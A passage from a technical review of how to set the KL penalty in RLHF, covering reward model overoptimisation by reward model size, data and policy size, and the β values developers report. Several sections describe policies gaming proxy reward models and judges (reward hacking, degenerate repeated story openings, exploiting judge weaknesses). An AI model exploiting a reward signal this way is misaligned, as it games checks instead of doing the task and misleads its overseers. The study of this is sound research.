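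They also caused a failure deliberately by removing the question from the reward model's input. Four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, once with the question visible and once with the answer alone. For a reward model from the Tulu family, accuracy with the question visible peaked at n = 64 and did not fall significantly after that. Without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4, or 0.6 nats, and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The answers and the reward model's weights were the same in both conditions. When the question was masked instead of removed, the drop was under one point and no longer significant, so the unfamiliar input format seems to have caused more of the drop than the missing information did. A developer who changes how prompts are presented to the reward model may therefore need to check the KL budget again.

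### Coefficient sweeps with different reward models

Ivison and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the best β changes with the reward model. They used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy against each of two reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, both trained on the same 60,908 comparisons. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average performance on 11 benchmarks dropped substantially as β decreased. With the larger one, performance was less sensitive to β and was best at a lower value. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

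This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models allow more drift, but the experiment does not establish that a larger best KL budget explains the lower β. By the Gaussian formula, a best β that is 35% lower could mean that the best KL budget was 2.4 times as large. It could also mean that the 70-billion-parameter model's scores were spread 35% less widely, with no change in the best budget. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise the rewards, and they report neither the spread of the scores nor the KL divergence at the end of the runs. The best β for the smaller reward model, 0.05, was also the highest value they tried, so its true optimum may be higher and the difference between the two models' best β values may be larger than reported.

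The transfer loss was probably small in either case. If average benchmark performance behaves like gold reward and both chosen coefficients are optimal, then by the formula above, using 0.05 with the larger reward model would lose 7% of PPO's 6-point gain (from 56.8 to 62.8), or about 0.4 points. Using 0.0325 with the smaller reward model would lose about 12% of a 5.4-point gain, or 0.7 points. A loss of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from the variation between the two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, that Ivison and colleagues give for what they describe as the same setup.

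The choice of benchmark made more difference. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of another model, performance was highest at the lowest KL coefficient. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell at low coefficients. Ivison and colleagues explain that the reward models were also trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them improved the result on AlpacaEval 2. When they continued one run for three epochs, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but GSM8K accuracy peaked after one epoch, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after about half an epoch. The best KL budget therefore depends on how quality is measured, and a measure that shares the reward model's biases will make the best budget look too large.

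*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a broader test of a single setting, with PPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter policy using 17 reward models and the β of 0.05 from Ivison and colleagues. Among the decent and good reward models, accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the policies trained against them performed about equally well. One coefficient thus appears to have worked for many reward models. However, each result comes from the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of hyperparameters. Because KL divergence grows during training, choosing a checkpoint amounts to choosing a KL budget, so each reward model received some tuning.

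Some reward models did much worse in those runs, especially those built on a different base model from the policy. Repeating their runs with a lower β of 0.0325 did not close the gap, so the mismatch between policy and reward model mattered more than this change in β. However, a lower β allows the policy to drift further, and drift may need to be more limited when the reward model is unreliable. *RewardBench 2* does not report a run with a higher β.

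A pessimistic reward model, one trained to avoid overestimating doubtful responses, can move the best setting much further. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a policy against such a model with no KL penalty, while its ordinary PPO baseline uses a coefficient of 0.05. A β tuned for one of these reward models would transfer poorly to the other even if their scores had the same spread.

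Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most recent sweep, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and state which is better. They trained policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes two responses, the reward model picks one, and an update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The DPO loss contains a coefficient that corresponds to β in the KL-penalised objective. Because the reward model gives no numerical scores, differences in reward scale cannot affect the result.

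They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and measured its quality by Elo ratings based on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing. Larger judges generally produced better policies. But all of these runs used a β of 0.02, so they don't show whether the best β changed with the judge. They also don't show the best KL budget for the largest judges, because with judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters, gold ratings were highest between steps 430 and 460 of runs that lasted about 460 steps, and might have risen further.

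Two judges of the same size, 4 billion parameters, led to different best stopping points. One gave its choice directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first and was more accurate on a fixed set of stories. Against the more accurate judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 points at about step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy kept rising. Against the less accurate judge, the gold rating peaked higher, near the end of the run. The policy, judge size and β were the same, so the best stopping point depended on how the judge had been trained and not only on its size or accuracy. Against an untrained version of the reasoning judge, the policy never rose above 542 points, but at step 460 it was ahead of the policy optimized against the trained version. Comparing reward models at a fixed budget can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

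Another result from Raychev and colleagues is further evidence against setting the KL budget from the reward model's accuracy. They saved the reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a more accurate reward model can improve true reward more slowly than training with a less accurate one. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore need different numbers of training steps, and possibly different KL budgets.

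With a single judge, Raychev and colleagues also tried β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The lowest value gave the highest gold rating, which peaked at 1,122 points, compared with 357 at a β of 0.1. The best β may be lower still, since 0.002 was the lowest value tested. Over these 260 or so steps, the higher coefficients seem mainly to have slowed useful learning. The runs don't establish a firm KL budget in nats, because Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL records, with some values below zero, and they caution against deriving a safe limit from them. Each curve also comes from a single run. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies trained with the two kinds of judge, and the result was inconclusive.

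### More comparisons, larger budget

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and found that more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better. They could not find as simple a formula for data as for size. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

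Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula in September 2026. Their theory concerns M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and concludes that the budget should grow like log(pM). In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_g. A prompt makes each response a valid candidate with probability p. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The expected gain in gold reward from any policy then satisfies

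$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma_g\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. Because the reference policy's choices are independent of the gold rewards, an inequality from information theory implies that a policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most K/t + tσ_g²/2, for any positive t. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ_g√(2K), which grows as the square root of KL divergence, the familiar pattern.

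The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of these responses are valid for a given prompt. Even with their exact gold rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. The largest of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than roughly σ_g√(2 log(2pM)). Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), further drift cannot raise the limit.

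Aouad and colleagues construct an example of a policy that comes close to this limit. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the valid responses at random and chooses the one that ranks highest. The gain approaches σ_g√(2K) until K reaches log(p√(2M)). They prove that the gain grows in the same way when preferences are noisy, meaning that the worse response sometimes wins.

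With p = 1, the example stops improving at about half the upper limit on the budget, because log √M is half of log M. For 300,000 comparisons, the two budgets are 6.7 and 13.3 nats. The theory determines how the best budget grows with data but leaves its size uncertain by about a factor of two, even if p is known. In practice nobody knows p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised quantity.

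The theory also explains only part of overoptimisation. In the constructed example, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward under any policy, so a larger budget can't lower gold reward, which levels off at the limit. A real reward model also makes confident errors on responses unlike any in its data, and these can cause gold reward to fall before the limit is reached. So log(pM) is better understood as the point past which more drift is useless than as a safe budget.

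To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons for each. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a formula in √(log M) fit this maximum reward with an R² of 0.992. A formula in log M fit almost as well (0.990), while √M and M fit worse (0.803 and 0.571). With the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit slightly less well (0.989 and 0.972), but its advantage over log M was statistically significant. The pattern also held when they flipped about a third of the labels to simulate noise, and when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting of the sampled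 responses.

These fits are to the height of the peak, so they support the claim that the achievable gain grows like √(log M), but only indirectly the claim that the best budget grows like log M. The experiment could not have tracked the best budget very far, because best-of-n selection from 8,192 responses reaches at most 8 nats of KL, and log M is already 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also did no reinforcement learning, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. Best-of-n and tilting both choose among responses that the reference policy has already written, whereas PPO can produce responses that would almost never occur in such a sample, and it uses more KL for the same gain.

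If the budget grows like log(pM), the best β changes little with the amount of data. With p = 1 and a fixed spread σ for the proxy scores, an increase from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. In the Gaussian formula, β is proportional to 1/√K, so it falls by only about 18%. The uncertain factor of two does not affect this, since it multiplies both budgets. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a developer who kept the old β would lose less than 2% of the gain. With p = 0.01, β would fall by 29% and the loss would be about 5%.

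A change in the spread of the scores, σ, could easily outweigh the effect of training on more comparisons. If a hundred times as much data also made σ 22% larger, the two effects would cancel and the best β would not change. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on different mixtures of comparisons differed by about 40% in σ. A developer who retrains a reward model on more data should therefore measure σ again before adjusting β for the number of comparisons.

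## Whether the best KL budget depends on the size of the policy

If a developer switches to a larger policy but keeps the same reward model, the reward model's errors stay the same, so the best KL budget changes only if the larger policy encounters those errors at a different KL divergence. In the one experiment that measured this directly, gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence across policy sizes. Later experiments cast some doubt on this result, but most of them recorded training steps instead of KL divergence, and some changed the reward model along with the policy.

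### Two policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both trained against a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results. The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and none of the runs had a KL penalty.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since one might expect a larger policy to overoptimise faster. Their tentative explanation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). This has the same form as a prior belief updated by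 evidence. A larger model may only be a better prior, meaning it models the human demonstrations more accurately, while the evidence from the reward model stays the same.

The three findings (a smaller gain, an equal gap and an equal peak) cannot all hold exactly. If proxy reward rises in proportion to √KL, as it roughly did, then an equal gap requires the same b in the fitted formula for gold reward. The gain at the peak is b times the value of √KL there, so a smaller gain means that the peak comes at a lower KL divergence. If the 6-billion-parameter policy gained 20% less, for example, its best KL budget would be 36% smaller. "Almost the same" may allow a shift of that size, but the two peaks need to agree only roughly for a budget to transfer. By the same formula, a developer who reused the small policy's budget would lose about 3% of the larger policy's gain. Even a budget of twice the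 best KL divergence loses only 8%, and half the best loses 5%.

This result supports reusing a KL budget, but not a KL coefficient (β). None of the runs used a penalty, so there was no β to compare. Two other observations suggest that the same β would take the two policies to different KL divergences. First, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps. If a developer reuses both β and the number of steps, and the run stops before it converges, the larger policy will fall short of the budget. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a policy that had reached half the budget would need about 1.4 times as many steps in total to reach all of it.

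The second observation applies to runs that do converge, where drift depends on σ, the spread of the reward model's scores. Gold reward rose less for the larger policy, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same, so proxy reward must also have risen less. In the Gaussian case, a smaller proxy gain at the same KL divergence means a smaller σ, and a fixed β would then stop the larger policy at a lower KL divergence. This inference is tentative because reward rose at similar rates for policies of seven sizes in Anthropic's runs, which suggests that σ stays about the same.

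Gao and colleagues describe their test of policy size as brief, and note that comparing two sizes, one five times the other, may not reveal every trend. They mostly used default PPO settings, and other settings might give different results. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which slows drift even without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

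They also warn that the trends may break down for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose. None of their models was that capable. Developers now train policies far more capable than GPT-3, so this warning matters more than it did in 2022.

### The same settings at several sizes

Other experiments have since found that larger policies gain less from RLHF. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against fixed reward models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. When the gain is small, there is less to lose from a wrong KL budget. If benchmark scores behave like gold reward, a run that ends at twice the best KL divergence would lose about 0.15 points of a 1.9-point gain.

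However, Hou and colleagues used one training strategy for all sizes and do not report how far each policy drifted. Larger policies have less room to improve, which may explain the whole decline. The strategy may also have suited the smallest policy best, in which case part of the decline would come from the strategy transferring poorly to larger policies.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, all with the same β of 0.05 and learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They used RLOO, which does the same job as PPO without a value model. Training with the KL penalty was stable at all three sizes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter policy drifted only a little. This fits the slower drift that Gao and colleagues saw in their larger policy. But stable training does not show that 0.05 was the best value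 for the largest policy, which might have gained more from a lower one.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that KL budgets depend on the model. Their evidence comes mainly from runs that replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy severely overoptimised at KL divergences that the smallest and largest policies tolerated. Strangely, the middle size did worst, and each configuration had only one run, although that policy failed at all six strengths of the bonus. An entropy bonus also encourages drift unrelated to reward. Each reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, so its size probably changed with the policy's. These runs are therefore weak evidence about budgets under an ordinary KL penalty.

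In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) changed only the policy. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using GRPO with a β of 0.01. GPT-4o-mini provided the proxy reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models checked the same criteria to provide a reference reward, which served as the gold reward. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini judged that the policies satisfied more criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of these newly satisfied criteria that all three stronger models rejected. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.

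The reference reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, 200 for the 14-billion one and 400 for the 32-billion one. The 32-billion run ended at step 400, so its true peak may be later. These runs give no evidence that larger policies peak sooner. The curve was flat near the top, so stopping the largest policy at step 325 instead of 400 would have lowered the reference reward by at most 0.13%. Running much too long did more damage. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, the 7-billion-parameter policy lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450.

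Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the KL divergence at these peaks, and their penalty was probably too weak to matter. GRPO normalises the rewards, so in the Gaussian case the optimum for a β of 0.01 is at a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. The experiment is good evidence about whether a stopping time transfers across policy sizes, but only indirect evidence about whether a KL budget does, and almost no evidence about β.

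### Direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods train a policy on a fixed set of preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Larger policies overoptimise less with these methods, but β has a different function than it does in PPO.

The methods start from the formula for the optimal policy. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

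The usual loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Let m be the margin between the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻:

$$m=\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}$$

The margin m is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response, in nats. DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function. The related methods IPO and SLiC minimise (βm − 1)² and max(0, 1 − βm), respectively.

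In these losses, β sets a target for the margin. IPO aims for a margin of exactly 1/β, which is 10 nats for a β of 0.1 and 100 nats for a β of 0.01. SLiC aims for at least 1/β. DPO has no finite target for a pair with only one label, but the pair has little further effect once its margin is several times 1/β. In PPO, β is the penalty per nat of divergence, which the developer estimates from the policy's own responses. One advantage of direct alignment is that β needs no correction for the scale of the reward scores, because no external reward model supplies them.

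The disadvantage is that the DPO loss contains no KL term. It depends on the difference between two log ratios, and both can fall together while probability moves to responses that nobody compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between A and B or puts all of it on C. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the KL divergence from it is 0.4 nats in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A DPO coefficient therefore doesn't determine a KL divergence, even in theory, and a developer can't expect a coefficient chosen for DPO to suit PPO.

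Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using each of the three methods with seven values of β. With no proxy reward to track, they measured quality on 256 held-out posts by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Across the values of β, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Overoptimisation set in early among the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak constraint, which usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising.

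At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger models did, won less often and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. A β high enough to limit the smallest model's drift would probably have been too high for the largest.

This seems to contradict the equal peaks that Gao and colleagues found, but in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model. Its log ratios define the reward it learns from the comparisons, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models tolerate more drift. Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length predicted the log ratio much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. This supports the explanation, because the small model had learned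 a crude reward that favoured or penalised length, which is a failure of reward modelling. The experiment is therefore a reason for developers who use DPO not to reuse β from a much smaller model, but it cannot separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size.

### Online DPO with a fixed judge

Online DPO separates the two again, because a second model, the judge, compares fresh responses from the policy. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on story writing, with a β of 0.02, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a 4-billion-parameter judge. They did this once with a judge that reasons before answering and once with a judge that only answers, and the result depended on which judge they used.

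| Policy size | When gold rating peaked with the reasoning judge | Elo lead of the answer-only judge's policy, peak against peak (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end, about step 460 | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end, about step 460 | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the reasoning judge, the larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak in that comparison, but it began to decline while the smallest two were still improving. With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and no policy declined early. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion one at step 450, both close to the end of training. The choice of judge mattered more as the policy grew, from almost no difference for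 the smallest policy to a much worse result with the reasoning judge for the largest (last column of the table).

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they say their runs do not identify the cause. The earlier peak could also mean that the larger policy reached the same KL divergence in fewer steps. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in PPO without a penalty, both peaks would occur at the same KL divergence only if the 8-billion-parameter policy's KL was about six times the smaller policy's at any given step. That seems unlikely, since the larger policy in the PPO experiment drifted more slowly than the smaller one. If both policies drifted at the same rate, the best budget for the larger one was about a sixth of the best budget for the smaller one. On the PPO curve, reusing the smaller policy's budget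 would then keep only a quarter of the larger policy's peak gain.

The KL records aren't enough to determine which of these happened. The saved values have no checkpoint labels, so Raychev and colleagues had to match them to checkpoints by their ratings. How the values were processed is also only partly known.

Their sweep over β from 0.1 down to 0.002 doesn't answer the question either, because it used only the 4-billion-parameter policy. The lowest value did best, although gold ratings were slightly higher at 0.02 than at 0.01. The recorded KL divergence at the peak rose from 0.061 for the highest β to 0.887 for the lowest, about a 15-fold increase for a 50-fold reduction in β. In the Gaussian case, converged runs would have shown a 2,500-fold increase. Even allowing for poor records, the runs with the lowest coefficients were probably far from convergence. The best β in such short runs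 depends heavily on how fast a policy learns, which may vary with its size, so 0.002 may not be best for a policy of 8 billion or 80 billion parameters.

The steady improvement under the answer-only judge should also be treated with some caution. The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, and its preferences were the training labels for the smaller judges. An answer-only judge may share more of the gold judge's errors than a reasoning judge does, so a policy could exploit both the answer-only judge and the gold judge without its gold rating falling. When the 4-billion-parameter policy trained against the answer-only judge reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line, which gives some reason for concern.

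### Whether larger policies find flaws sooner

The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that policy size hardly affects the best KL budget, because the reward model's errors determine where gold reward peaks. The runs with a reasoning judge suggest instead that a larger policy exploits those errors sooner and so needs a smaller budget.

Research on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, is also divided. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size in its test environment, and that its measure of hacking then rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found that nearly all coding agents did well on tests they could see, but that stronger agents had a smaller gap between those scores and their scores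 on hidden tests of the same software. A more capable model can often pass a test by doing the task properly, so it has less need to exploit a flaw. Neither paper reports a KL divergence with these results, and *SpecBench* measures capability by the score on a general knowledge exam, which is only loosely related to model size.

Equal KL divergence may also not mean an equal change in behaviour. If the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability p, making it certain takes at least log(1/p) nats. Suppose a small reference policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts and a large one once in 10. Solving it every time then takes at least 4.6 nats for the small policy and 2.3 for the large one, so the same budget can produce more change in the large policy. Studies of forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, give mixed support for treating KL as a common scale. *RL's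 Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted forgetting in both supervised and reinforcement learning. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. Model size seems to be part of the reason. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), further fine-tuning reduced safety and helpfulness as KL divergence grew, but larger models lost less at a similar divergence.

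An exploit that the reference policy produces with probability p also takes log(1/p) nats of KL to produce reliably, which may reconcile the two readings. Any model can pad an answer with extra words. If the small and large reference policies are about equally likely to do so, the exploit takes the same KL for both, and gold reward peaks at the same KL. An exploit that requires skill, such as a story written to suit a judge's particular line of reasoning, might occur once in a million responses from a small model and once in a thousand from a large one. It would then take 13.8 nats for the small model and 6.9 for the large one. The 12-million-parameter reward model that Gao and colleagues used probably had many simple flaws, which would hide any advantage of a more capable policy. Nobody has tested this explanation. A larger policy is also more likely to write good responses, so it needs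 less KL to improve, which could offset the effect.

The first reading has better support for a modest increase in policy size, because it rests on measured KL divergences and a budget can be off by a factor of two without much harm. No published experiment shows where the peak lies after an increase from a few billion parameters to several hundred billion. If larger policies do exploit flaws in the reward model sooner, a budget taken from a small policy will be too large, which is more harmful than one that is too small. A developer making such a jump should treat the small policy's budget as an upper limit until gold evaluations on the large policy show that more drift still helps.

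## Coefficients that developers report for models of different sizes

The coefficient sweeps described so far stop at policies of 13 billion parameters. Some developers have published the β they used for much larger policies, which gives a rough idea of practice at that scale. Few of these values come with evidence that they were the best choice.

The table covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistants, Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and the Allen Institute for AI's open Tülu 3 models. It also includes two reports from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

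| Model | Policy size | β | Reward | Normalisation | Where the KL term sits | Sweep over β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 0.02 | Learned | Mean score shifted to 0 | Reward | Yes, size not stated |
| Anthropic's assistants, 2022 | 13M to 52B | 0.001 | Learned | None reported | Reward | None reported |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 7B, 13B | 0.01 | Learned | Scores whitened | Reward | None reported |
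| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 34B, 70B | 0.005 | Learned | Scores whitened | Reward | None reported |
| Tülu 3 | 8B | 0.05 | Verifiable, 10 points if correct | Advantages whitened | Reward | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | 70B | 0.07 | Verifiable, 10 points if correct | Advantages whitened | Reward | Development runs, no results given |
| Tülu 3 | 405B | 0.05 | Verifiable | Advantages whitened | Reward | None reported |
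| DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 (first stage) | 671B | 0.001 | Verifiable | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Loss | None reported |
| DeepSeek's V3.2 | 671B | Varies by domain, no figures | Verifiable and learned | Group mean subtracted | Loss | Mentioned, no figures |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows date from 2022, so they are no guide to how either company trains its current models.

### InstructGPT's sweep

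Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with a range of KL coefficients and asked people to rate the responses. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. They then used 0.02 for all three model sizes. They do not state which size they used for this test, but it was probably 1.3 billion parameters, as in most of their other side experiments. If so, they reused the value for a policy 135 times as large.

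"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports no check of β at 175 billion parameters. The developers did retune the learning rate, scanning a tenfold range for the two smaller policies, but they could try only two values for the largest. They also mixed ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning to stop the policy from losing old abilities. They report that a single weight for this extra term worked well from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, but make no such claim for β. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, so a β of 0.02 was clearly usable at that size, but another value might have done better.

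The extra term also makes the result harder to reuse because, like the KL penalty, it keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. A developer who trains without it might need a different β. However, the KL penalty could not replace the extra term. In a separate sweep on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, Ouyang and colleagues removed the term and raised β as far as 2, a hundred times their usual value. The policy still did worse than the original GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, and its reward fell sharply.

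It is a little surprising that 0.02 was so much better than 0. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the optimum for a β of 0.02 would be at 1,250 nats in the Gaussian case, and a penalty that weak should hardly affect a run of ordinary length. The scores may have had a much smaller spread, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report. A standard deviation of 0.13 would put the optimum at about 20 nats. Alternatively, much of the policy's drift may not increase the reward, and even a weak penalty can suppress that part of the drift because no gain in reward offsets it. A small β could then help even when it is far too small to hold the policy at the peak of gold reward.

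### Llama 2 and Tülu 3

Meta used a β of 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Meta gives no reason for the change, but a difference in reward scale probably does not explain it, because Meta whitened the reward scores before subtracting the penalty.

Halving β may not have made much difference, because early stopping probably did more than β to determine the final KL. With whitened scores, the Gaussian optimum is at 5,000 nats for a β of 0.01 and at 20,000 nats for 0.005. Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. If a run had drifted by 20 nats, the penalty would have reduced the reward by 0.2 standard deviations with the higher coefficient and 0.1 with the lower one.

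The Tülu 3 coefficients in the table are from the last stage of training, which used verifiable rewards for school maths, competition maths and following precise instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the developers tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 during development and up to 0.15 in the final runs, and chose 0.05. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the model card for Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B* lists 0.07, but the developers' longer account gives a value ten times higher, 0.7, in one place. The lower value appears twice and is more likely to be right. The card also lists 100,000 episodes for this run, while the longer account lists 400,000.

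Either figure is higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.05, so β rose with size in Tülu 3 and fell with size in Llama 2. A power law through Llama 2's values at 7 and 70 billion parameters, starting from Tülu 3's 0.05 at 8 billion, gives a β of about 0.015 at 405 billion. A power law through Tülu 3's own values at 8 and 70 billion gives about 0.09. Tülu 3's developers used 0.05 at 405 billion, so no simple rule based on size fits these choices, though they say that the cost of training limited how much they could tune.

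The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 run also doesn't show that the larger model needed a stronger penalty. Its KL divergence stayed well below 1 nat throughout, so a β of 0.07 subtracted less than 0.07 points from the reward, compared with the 10 points given for a correct answer. A lower β would therefore hardly have changed the result. The developers think the KL divergence stayed low probably because the learning rate was a third of the one they used in the 8-billion-parameter experiments. According to Ai2, the average benchmark score rose only from 75.9 to 76.0 in this stage.

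Several other settings changed along with size:

- Meta fine-tuned its smaller models on high-scoring responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so those policies had already learned from a larger one.
- The Tülu 3 developers increased the batch size from 224 responses for the 8-billion-parameter model to 640 for the 70-billion one and 1,856 for the 405-billion one.
- They trained the 405-billion-parameter model on competition maths only, and for just 75 steps, because they ran short of compute. Ai2 reports that its score on the MATH benchmark still rose from 59.9 to 67.3.

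In an earlier stage of Tülu 3's training, which used DPO, the developers set β to 5 at every model size. Their version of DPO divides each log ratio by the length of the response, so for a 200-token response this is equivalent to an ordinary DPO coefficient of 0.025. They chose 5 after tests on an early 8-billion-parameter model and reused it at 70 and 405 billion parameters, but lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

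Those early tests show how strongly the best β can depend on other settings. The model started with an average score of 55.7. After three passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it scored 46.8 with a β of 2, 53.4 with 5, 55.2 with 10 and 55.7 with 15. The best score of all the combinations tried was 57.3, with a β of 5 and only one pass, although the three-pass results alone would suggest choosing 15 or more. A developer who reuses a β of 5 with a different number of passes may lose much more than the difference in scores between 5 and 15 would suggest.

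### Comparing values between developers

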